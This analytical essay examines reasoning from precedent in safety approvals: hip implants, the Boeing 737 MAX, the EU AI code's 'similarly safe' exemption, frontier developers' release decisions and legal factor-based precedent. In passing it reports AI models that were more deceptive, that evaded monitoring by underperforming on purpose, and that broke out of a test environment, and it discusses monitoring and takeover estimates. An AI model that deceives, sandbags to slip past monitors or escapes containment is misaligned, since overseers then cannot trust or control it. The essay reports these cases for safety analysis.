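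By 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales was reporting that about 13% of patients with the XL needed further surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. The Australian registry had first reported high revision rates in the ASR range in 2007, a year before the FDA cleared the XL, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. DePuy withdrew the XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010. Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have caught the problem, since the Australian data showed a high revision rate after only nine months.

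The ASR should arguably never have been eligible for clearance by comparison with an accepted device. Congress had always intended high-risk devices to go through full approval, and in 1990 it told the FDA to schedule the change. In 2001, an expert panel advised that metal-on-metal hips should stay in the high-risk class. But the FDA did not require full approval for them until February 2016 (FDA, *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval*, 2016), and it granted both ASR clearances in the interim.

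### Recalls, and attempts at reform

One failed hip implant can't show whether the whole approval route is unsound. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices that had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates (the earlier devices cited to justify their authorization), 56 had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. Devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched devices with other predicates (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

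The new devices may have inherited a flaw, or some kinds of device may be hard to make safe in any generation. Either way, a reviewer should treat a recalled predicate as a warning. Class I recalls also leave out some serious failures. For example, the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 100 Acetabular Implant, 52 mm* (2010) places the recall of an ASR cup in the middle category.

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) process could not become a real check on safety while the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device, and it recommended replacing the process. It found the available data too poor to show whether cleared devices were safe. It did not think unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, and it accepted that long clinical use gives some confidence even in devices nobody has assessed.

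In *Public Citizen Applauds IOM's Findings and Recommendations*, a statement for a consumer group, Carome welcomed the verdict and described the process as broken beyond repair. Defenders of the process had pointed to the small number of Class I recalls. Rita Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the ASR, wanted randomised trials for high-risk devices. She noted in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even full approval doesn't always require them.

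Full approval also has limits. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation* reports that Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices that had gone through it. Most of the features they examined, including features of the pre-approval studies, were not significantly associated with later recalls. They concluded that evaluation before approval gives little information by itself about later safety, so close monitoring after release is critical.

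Nearly all devices still use the 510(k) route. In 2018 the FDA considered publicly listing devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. It decided against this after public comments, because an old implant may have a long safety record, while software is often better compared with a recent product. MedTech Dive reports a study that also counts against an age limit. It found that devices with older predicates had fewer recalls, perhaps because there had been more time to find the older devices' faults.

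The FDA's 2023 draft instead recommends choosing a predicate that the agency cleared using well-established methods, that performs at least as well as expected, and that has no unresolved safety problems or design-related recall. The draft isn't binding, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed it as "under construction".

### A changed aircraft

Aviation authorities let a manufacturer certify a new model as a change to an approved design. The manufacturer generally has to meet current rules for the parts of the aircraft that a significant change affects, and can follow older rules for the rest. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a change to a design it first certified in 1967.

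The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail, so that the aircraft would handle like the earlier model. The software acted on the reading from a single sensor. That reading was wrong on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down on both flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

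Boeing treated MCAS as an extension of a system on earlier 737s. MCAS could at first move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated, but Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and that Boeing had not kept all the certification documents up to date. As a result, the FAA never assessed MCAS as one complete function. The panel recommended that authorities evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft.

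Reviewers also accepted Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and correct it as they would a familiar fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure, which on the real flights set off several other alarms at once. On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop the automatic tail movement by pulling back on the control column, but this did not stop MCAS.

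### When resemblance is enough

The ASR XL would probably not have met the first condition of the railway test. Its distant predecessors had failed in use, and its immediate predecessor had been on the American market for three years, too short to measure a five-year failure rate. The other conditions would have been less useful for ruling it out, because surgeons put both versions into similar patients for similar reasons.

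The 737 MAX is a harder case because earlier 737s had a long record and flew similar routes in similar weather. But the MAX differed in its functions and interfaces, because software could now move the tail in a new way and the pilots' usual response did not stop it. A reviewer would have needed a complete description of the change to find this. A strict rule about deviations is of little use if the company's list of them is incomplete, so an assessor has to look for differences independently.

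A comparison with an accepted system is only as good as the direct evidence behind it. If a company compares its system with the latest version, and that version was itself approved by comparison, the reviewer should instead compare the new system with the last version that somebody properly tested or observed. The reviewer also needs to consider the whole system, including the people who operate it, because a familiar part can behave differently in a new combination. An accepted system must also be able to lose that status. Railway companies can't use a reference system that would no longer qualify for approval, but device makers can still cite products that their manufacturers have recalled.

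A reviewer should also demand closer resemblance when the consequences of a wrong comparison would be harder to reverse. A railway can lock a faulty door and repair it overnight, but surgeons could remove a faulty ASR hip implant only by operating on the patient again.

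## How AI developers and regulators use earlier models and decisions as precedents

Like the railway reference system, the EU code of practice lets AI developers compare a new model with an accepted one. If they show that the new model is "similarly safe or safer", they can skip several of the code's duties. Developers also use precedents less formally, citing earlier models or decisions as reasons to decide a new case the same way. For example, they sometimes apply one risk assessment to several models or point to what a competitor has released.

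### The European rule

The developer makes the comparison separately for each large-scale risk, so a new model might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. Appendix 2.1 of the European Commission's text sets three conditions for the earlier model, called the safe reference model:

- The model was on the market before the code came out in July 2025. Otherwise, the developer must have put it through the full risk assessment, found its risks acceptable and filed a report on it with the EU's AI Office.
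- The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code presumes this for a developer's own models. To use another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

Appendix 2.2 sets three more for the new model:

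- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks. These must cover general ability as well as abilities relevant to the risk. The developer can disregard a minor increase in ability if it doesn't materially raise the risk.
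- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially risen.

The developer also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

Suppose Larch, the invented developer, has fully assessed its main model and now wants to sell a smaller, cheaper one. The smaller model scores 61% on a virology benchmark, compared with 66% for the main model, and does slightly worse on general benchmarks. Based on these scores, Larch could rely on the main model's assessment. But if Larch has dropped the filter to save money, it can't rely on that assessment, because the change in safeguards could raise the risk. If Larch keeps the filter but connects the model to laboratory robots, it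 has to consider a new route to harm that the benchmarks don't measure.

The condition on general ability makes the rule useful mostly for smaller models, cheaper versions and modest updates. A company's new flagship model normally beats the last one on general benchmarks, so it would fail the test for every risk, including risks where nothing relevant had changed, unless the company could show that the improvement was minor.

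A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside testing for that risk before release. After release, the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates it would otherwise send the AI Office on its most capable models. It still has to analyse the risks, run its own tests, apply safeguards and file the report.

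All of these exemptions reduce outside scrutiny. Once the developer has judged its own model to be similar, it no longer needs outside evaluators, who are the most likely to discover that it isn't. The main remaining check is the AI Office. Under Measure 7.3, the developer must explain in its report how both models meet their conditions, and under Measure 7.4 it must justify the absence of outside evaluators. The AI Office can also ask for more samples of the model's test outputs, but academics may see none of this material.

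### Old models, long chains and the choice of benchmark

The exemption for models released before July 2025 resembles the American rule for medical devices sold before 1976, since neither the older models nor the older devices had to be systematically assessed. The exemption for models is probably less dangerous, because a new model can rely on it only if it is about as weak as a model from mid-2025. The exemption therefore becomes less useful as models improve.

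Chains of comparisons could be a bigger problem, as they are for medical devices. If each of Larch's new models scores one point above the last, within the benchmark's margin of error, then after ten comparisons the score has risen by the whole ten-point safety margin in Larch's policy.

The code doesn't clearly rule out using one "similarly safe" model as the reference for the next. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and elsewhere the code describes a "similarly safe" model as having skipped parts of it. On a strict reading, such a model can't serve as a reference. A developer could reply that the model completed everything the code required of it. The AI Office could settle the matter by requiring every comparison to be with a model that outsiders have tested.

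The result also depends on which benchmark the developer uses. Anthropic doesn't plan to release its internal model "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, or about one month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A developer could therefore truthfully describe Model 2 as either slightly or much more capable. The code's requirement for risk-specific benchmarks helps only if the developer picks ones that show such differences.

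Comparisons under the code are between single versions of models, so a reviewer should also check that both versions had comparable safeguards when tested. A filter can lower a model's score on dangerous questions without changing what the model could do if someone bypassed the filter.

If the reference model loses its status, for example because someone finds a dangerous ability in it, the developer has six months to find another reference model or carry out the duties it skipped. A model could be out of date before anyone has to reassess it. In 2026, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and then to Mythos 5.1 in about five months.

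### Applying one conclusion to other models

Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion about automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 and every weaker Anthropic model. The company's commitments also let it rely on existing analysis. It promised sabotage risk reports only for future frontier models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Under its July 2026 policy, it has to publish a separate analysis of a newly released model only if it judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Other models can wait for the next regular report, due every three to six months, where Anthropic may assess similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

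A developer can argue a fortiori that what held in an earlier case should hold even more strongly in a new one. For example, if a strong model can't help someone build a weapon, a weaker model shouldn't be able to either. This reasoning saves testers from repeating work on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

Whether one model is weaker than another depends on the measure. Mythos 5 scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber tests but lower on the test of substituting for researchers (50.3% to 54.8%), so a conclusion about one model doesn't automatically apply to the other. A less capable model may also have older filters or be worse at following instructions, which capability scores don't measure.

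An earlier conclusion can also lose support. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026, in a report that also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. When a company revises a verdict, it should reassess every model it had judged using the old one, which is easier if it has kept a list of them.

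Anthropic has also used its experience with weaker models as evidence about a stronger one, which is much harder to justify. Its February risk report and its April report on Mythos Preview both have a section called "Experience with prior models". According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and earlier models had been in use for some time without consistently defying their instructions, and that this was some evidence that Mythos Preview wouldn't either. Anthropic admitted that the evidence was weak. Its system card describes a "striking leap" in Mythos Preview's benchmark scores, so the new model could have been able to do things that earlier models couldn't.

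The record also came from models that many people had used. In its review of the case for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not been publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents. Mythos Preview had not been publicly deployed when Anthropic made the argument.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert levels below its capability thresholds so that tests can give warning before a model reaches a threshold. If a model scores below the alert level, the company assumes it will stay below the threshold until the next round of tests. Suppose the threshold is 50 points, the alert level is 40, and better tools and prompting add 2 points a month. A model that scores just under 40 will stay below the threshold for about five months. If the gains double to 4 points a month, it will stay below for only about two and a half months. The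 assumption is reasonable when progress is steady and tests are frequent, but it can fail after a sudden improvement like the one Anthropic saw with Mythos Preview.

The EU code allows another comparison, with a weaker standard of proof. A developer doesn't have to meet the code's security requirements for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. This makes sense for a model that is worse at everything, but the European Commission doesn't specify how to measure "inferior" here, and a model that is worse on average could still be better at one dangerous task. The exemption also applies even if nobody has found the downloadable model safe, so one company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can remove the security requirements for every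 weaker model.

### When a competitor has already released something similar

That exemption relies on marginal risk, and developers have started to write the same reasoning into their own policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to bring the absolute risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, citing a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

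Under the new policy, Anthropic still has to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If it finds that the industry-wide risk from such systems is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must also explain publicly how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but if the argument about Anthropic's small contribution plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

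Anthropic also promises to delay a model that crosses its automated research threshold if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises the same if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has a comparable model and can't make that argument, though Anthropic says it may still choose to pause.

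OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to stay more protective than the other developer.

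There is a good case for such clauses. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects few people and denies everyone else its benefits. A company is unlikely to keep a promise that would put it out of business, and outsiders are better off knowing that in advance. GovAI concluded that honesty about constraints was on balance better than commitments a company won't keep, although whether Anthropic's change does good overall depends on how Anthropic applies it and how others react.

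The objection is that each release lowers the standard for the next. Suppose a developer called Larch has a filter that lets through 1% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a similar model whose filter lets through 2%. Larch relaxes its own filter to 1.9%. Another rival releases a model at 4%, and Larch moves to 3.9%. Larch has been more protective than its rival at every step, but its filter fails almost four times as often as it did at the start. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this only if the company applied it to all its adjustments together.

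Anthropic defines a marginal-risk analysis as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Whether those risks are unavoidable is often debatable, because a competitor may have released its model in response to Anthropic's last one. Two companies can each cite the other's model as a fact they can't change, even though either might have held back if the other had. The argument that a risk is unavoidable is much stronger for downloadable weights, which nobody can recall, than for a model that a competitor could still restrict.

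Measuring uplift against a fixed baseline, such as the best AI models of 2023 in Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, limits the problem. The company then has to admit that a model is dangerous before arguing that the extra danger is acceptable.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present reusable templates that cover comparative arguments, including a pattern for marginal risk. They note that developers often compare AI systems with existing human or automated systems that nobody has formally certified. An argument that the new system is "no worse than baseline" then shows only that it is no worse than something of unknown safety. For instance, a government department that replaces its staff with an AI system for scoring tenders can't rely on a comparison with the staff's error rate unless somebody has measured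 it.

A good template would require the developer to name the baseline, say who found it acceptable, and list what has changed since. It would also help with a problem raised by Lee and colleagues, that a supplier may update a model without the knowledge of the organisation using it. The organisation would then be comparing the baseline with a model it no longer runs. A reviewer can't tell from a template whether the developer's answers are true, but can more easily spot an unsupported baseline.

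### Four decisions that others can now cite

Companies can also cite their past decisions, which may predict their behaviour better than their written thresholds do. thezvi expects a developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it hasn't.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, meant mainly to prevent its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring these safeguards, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included filters, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for reporting ways around the filters, and tighter security.

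The decision is a precedent for acting before the evidence is conclusive. But about a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was many users getting past the filters, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That is a fair argument, but a company that says it has "applied ASL-3" should specify which version.

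In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability as the reason. The decision is a precedent for restricting access to a model that could help both attackers and defenders. It is less relevant to biological weapons, because defenders can't simply install a fix against them.

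**Claude Fable 5, June 2026.** Two months later, Anthropic made Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, calling the release "deliberately more conservative". The safeguards pass any cyber request they detect to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

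Anthropic in effect used Opus 4.8 as a reference system. The comparison holds only while the safeguards detect the request. Someone who gets past them, as the UK institute's testers did for single questions, is using the much stronger Mythos 5. The underlying model was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, so the April and June decisions differed mainly in the safeguards. A developer can't cite Fable 5 to justify releasing a similar model with weaker or less tested safeguards.

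Fable 5 is also a poor precedent on biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the underlying model was below the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If the next developer cites only the conclusion, the decision will look more certain than it was.

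**GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026.** OpenAI shelved this model shortly before its planned October launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model improved on its predecessor in some ways, including less "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). But it was also more deceptive and did worse in two safety evaluations, which Free Press Journal could not identify from the original newspaper report (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

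This is the only one of the four in which a developer abandoned a planned release because of how the model behaved. Outsiders can cite it to argue that gains elsewhere don't make up for a loss of honesty. They can't use it to show how large a loss is too much, because Jain's public explanation included no scores. It is also unclear whether the model failed because it was worse than its predecessor or because it fell below a fixed standard. If OpenAI only requires each model to behave as well as the last one, a badly behaved release would make the next one easier to approve.

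### Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and published several comparisons with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A reviewer who accepts, for the sake of argument, that Sol was safe enough can then ask whether that conclusion still applies to Astra given each difference between the two models.

| What changed | Does the conclusion about Sol still apply? |
|---|---|
| Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak | Yes for ordinary misuse, but a successful attacker gains more |
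| Astra's higher-severity misbehaviour drew about half as many flags | Yes, if the monitoring catches the same share of it |
| Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor | No, because Sol's results relied on easier monitoring |
| Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold | No, because Astra could do kinds of damage that Sol's record doesn't cover |
| OpenAI has tightened its internal controls | Partly, because the new controls have a shorter record |

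The evidence that Astra is better at resisting jailbreaks comes from OpenAI's own offline tests and from attacks by internal and external testers. This is direct evidence about Astra, so it would count in Astra's favour even without the comparison.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. The fall in flags is harder to interpret because OpenAI's ability to monitor the model's written reasoning also decreased substantially, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. In tests that set Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded by underperforming on purpose. Those tests don't show that it hides anything in normal use.

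Suppose each model misbehaves seriously 100 times, and the monitoring catches 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra would then get half as many flags even though both models misbehave equally often. The number of flags would also halve if the monitoring were equally good for both models and Astra misbehaved half as often. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by having people check a random sample of unflagged tasks. It could also compare the models using a monitor that looks only at their actions, so that harder-to-read reasoning wouldn't affect the count.

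Even if Astra really does misbehave half as often as Sol, it could still cause more harm. If its hacking ability makes the average incident three times as damaging, its expected harm is 50% higher than Sol's. A reviewer can't use Sol's record to estimate how much damage a model at the Critical level would do.

The new internal controls include stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does and writes, and a behavioural test it must pass before internal use. OpenAI introduced them partly because other OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment and into the developer platform Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved, but a developer that cites its earlier models' good behaviour in support of a new one should count their bad behaviour too. The incident is a reason to doubt the controls OpenAI had been using on its earlier models.

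Under the EU rule, Astra could not count as "similarly safe or safer" than Sol for cyberattacks, because the increase in its cyber ability was not minor. OpenAI could still reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that remain appropriate. For attacks that Astra carries out or assists, OpenAI would need evidence about Astra itself, starting with how much misbehaviour its monitoring misses.

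## What makes a comparison with an earlier case sound

A reviewer comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol has to judge, for each difference between them, whether an old conclusion still applies. Judges in common-law countries do something similar when a lawyer cites an earlier ruling. Since the 1980s, researchers in law and computing have tried to describe this reasoning precisely enough for a program to carry it out.

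### Citing a case and answering it

*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) presents HYPO, a program that argues trade secret disputes. The paper starts from the idea that a judge decides a case because of some facts and in spite of others. Researchers now call such facts factors. Some are either present or absent, such as a promise of secrecy, and others come in degrees, such as the number of outsiders who know the secret. HYPO finds the past cases that share the most factors with the new one and uses them to argue for each side in turn.

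In an example based on a real lawsuit, Crown Industries accused a competitor of stealing its design for part of an automatic door opener, although Crown had itself disclosed the design to a few outsiders. The argument has three steps:

1. For the competitor, HYPO cites *Midland-Ross*, in which a company lost after disclosing its secrets to outsiders.
2. For Crown, HYPO distinguishes that case, because the company had told 100 outsiders and Crown had told only a few. It also cites a counterexample, *Data General*, in which the company won despite telling 6,000.
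3. For the competitor, HYPO distinguishes *Data General*, because those 6,000 people had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's outsiders had not.

HYPO then changes the facts to see what the argument depends on. If Crown's outsiders had also promised secrecy, *Data General* would be the closest case and Crown's position would be much stronger. A reviewer can test a release decision the same way, for example by asking whether the developer would still cite an earlier model if that model had run without a filter.

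### When a precedent leaves no choice

HYPO generates the best arguments for both sides and leaves the decision to people. The philosopher John Horty later worked out an a fortiori rule for when a precedent settles a new case. The rule requires the new case to be decided the same way as the earlier one if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome on every factor.

*A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint* (Prakken, 2021) sets out exactly when a precedent constrains a new case. If factors are either present or absent, the new case must have every factor that favoured the earlier outcome and no new factor against it. If factors come in degrees, the new case must be at least as favourable to that outcome on each of them. If it is less favourable on any factor, the decision-maker may distinguish the precedent.

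The rule never trades one factor off against another, so people can apply it without agreeing on how much each factor matters. They only have to agree on whether each factor counts for or against the decision.

Suppose a developer, Larch, has already decided whether to release three models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and now has to decide on Maple, Oak and Rowan. A lower capability score, safeguards that withstand expert attack for longer, tighter access and less unsupervised work by the model all count in favour of release.

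| Model | Dangerous-capability score | Days safeguards withstood attack | Access | Longest unsupervised task | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 44 | 10 | Public API | 2 hours | Released |
| Birch | 20 | 0 | Downloadable weights | 1 hour | Released |
| Cedar | 60 | 5 | Public API | 8 hours | Refused |
| Maple | 40 | 12 | Public API | 2 hours | Must release |
| Oak | 52 | 20 | Public API | 2 hours | Open |
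| Rowan | 40 | 12 | Public API | 2 hours | Depends on a new factor |

Maple is at least as good as Alder on all four factors, so if Larch stands by its decision on Alder, it has to release Maple.

Oak is a harder case. Larch can cite Alder, but a reviewer can distinguish it because Oak scores eight points higher on dangerous capability. The reviewer can cite Cedar, but Larch can distinguish it because Cedar's safeguards failed much sooner and Cedar worked unsupervised for four times as long. Larch may believe that Oak's better safeguards make up for its greater capability, but it needs evidence because none of the precedents establishes this. Larch also can't settle the matter by asking which precedent is closer, because Prakken proves that when a new case differs in relevant ways from two precedents with opposite outcomes, neither set of differences contains the other.

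Rowan has the same scores as Maple, but all its copies share a memory, so one user can build on what another has taught it. No earlier model had this feature. If shared memory counts against release, Larch can distinguish Alder, but if it counts in favour or makes no difference, Larch has to release Rowan. Larch can't determine from the precedents which is right. Worse, if Larch leaves shared memory off its list of factors, Rowan looks identical to Maple and the rule requires its release. Prakken acknowledges this limitation: the version for graded factors assumes every factor has a value in every case.

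Law has no formula for deciding a case that differs importantly from the precedents. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing judges with AI models, Caputo (2026) observes that values play a greater role in such decisions. The judge then gives reasons, which later judges can use.

### What the strict rule prevents, and what it misses

Horty's rule prevents the gradual decline that American medical device approvals allow. A model that has to be released because of Maple is at least as good as Maple on every factor, and therefore at least as good as Alder. However many such decisions follow one another, no model released this way is worse than the first, as long as Larch doesn't excuse small losses as measurement error.

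A single precedent also has to match the new case on every factor. Larch can't justify a model that scores 44 and has downloadable weights by citing Alder for the score and Birch for the weights. DePuy combined precedents in roughly this way for its ASR XL hip.

The drawback is that the rule, like the EU code's test for "similarly safe" models, will rarely support approving a company's most capable model. It can still require a refusal. If Larch stands by its decision on Cedar, it must also refuse any publicly available model that is at least as capable and autonomous as Cedar and has no better safeguards.

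The way Larch records its factors can also lead it to a wrong conclusion. If it had written only "tested safeguards: yes", it would have treated five days of resistance and twenty as equal, so it should record the number of days. Researchers disagree about a related problem in models where basic facts add up to broader factors. Trevor Bench-Capon objected that such models can give wrong outcomes because they ignore how strongly the facts establish a factor. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) replies that some of his examples treat the broader factor as a matter of degree, and that a version with graded factors handles them.

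Missing information can also make a comparison unsound. Prakken shows that the basic rule can't distinguish an absent factor from one that nobody has information about. Larch could therefore count "no known misuse" in a model's favour without having looked for misuse.

A precedent can also apply to more cases if the decision-maker gave reasons. In an example Prakken uses, someone spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of their income there. A court ruled that their home for tax purposes had changed, and added that 12 months would have been enough. A second person was away for 24 months and earned 75% abroad. On the facts alone, a later court could distinguish the first case because the second stay was shorter. If the first court's reason also binds, the later court has to reach the same result.

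Alder's safeguards lasted ten days, so its record provides no evidence that five would have been safe. If Larch had nevertheless written that five days of resistance would have been enough for Alder, its decision would also cover a similar model whose safeguards lasted seven. A reviewer should check whether a developer's stated reason is broader than the evidence supports.

### Why the earlier result happened

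Horty's rule doesn't specify which factors Larch should put on the list. Counting similarities is a poor way to choose them. Some similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion and others count against it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains. For example, the discovery of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes lends some support to the idea of life on Mars. Ancient Mars was warmer than Mars is today, so Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely. But cold makes life less likely, so the discovery doesn't support life on Mars today more strongly than life on ancient Mars.

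The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes a two-part test. Whoever makes the comparison must first state how the known features of the earlier case are connected with its result, then check that the same connection could hold in the new case and that no critical difference blocks it.

The encyclopedia's legal example illustrates the test. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer made ill by a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. A crane is more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the principle did not apply to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about the defects.

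Suppose a developer, Larch, argues that its new model, Oak, is safe to release because its earlier model, Alder, ran for eleven months without known misuse. If Alder's filter stopped determined attackers, the record supports releasing Oak as long as the filter works equally well on it. If attackers ignored Alder because it was too weak to be useful, the record doesn't support releasing Oak, which is more capable. To find out which explanation is right, Larch could look at how many people tried to misuse Alder and how far they got. If it still can't tell, it hasn't passed the first part of the test.

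The test can also help with Rowan. Suppose the safeguards lasted twelve days partly because the testers had to start again in every conversation. Attackers faced the same obstacle when Alder was in real use, but shared memory would let them build on one another's progress. Shared memory therefore counts against release, and Larch can't rely on the comparison with Alder.

Mary Hesse, another philosopher, set the stricter condition that the connection in the earlier case must be causal. The encyclopedia calls this too restrictive. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity and suggested that metal points would attract lightning as they attract electricity. He knew of no causal connection, but he proposed an experiment to test the suggestion. Developers often can't explain why a model behaved well. A strong correlation may still give them a good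 reason to run a particular test, though it is a much weaker reason to skip one.

John Norton objects to any general rule for analogies because each analogy depends on particular facts about the things compared. He is probably right that no formula can replace those facts, but Bartha's test still helps a reviewer decide which facts to ask for.

### Which past cases to count

When no single precedent is close enough, a developer may look at how often things went wrong in a group of past cases. But an event belongs to many groups with different rates, which philosophers and statisticians call the reference class problem. Suppose Larch has released twelve models and people seriously misused one of them. Three of the twelve, including the misused one, were the most capable on the market when they came out. If the next model will also be the most capable, its estimated chance of serious misuse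 is 1 in 12 based on all the releases, or 1 in 3 based on those three. The smaller group resembles the new model more closely, but three cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

The choice matters even more for events that have never happened. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for disaster caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI) with superhuman abilities. The survey won a prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. These are some of its average estimates for a period of fifty years:

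| Reference class | What the figure measures | Average | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species, such as humans | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | AI may not cause extinction in the ways that species do |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | No invention has caused it, so the starting assumption largely determines the figure |
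| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everyone | 0.07% | It extrapolates from much smaller incidents |
| Other suggested threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | An asteroid doesn't pursue goals |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. The averages also depend on the method used. Freitas-Groff's geometric mean for the first class, which gives low estimates more influence, is only 0.5%. Depending on how the classes are combined, the estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

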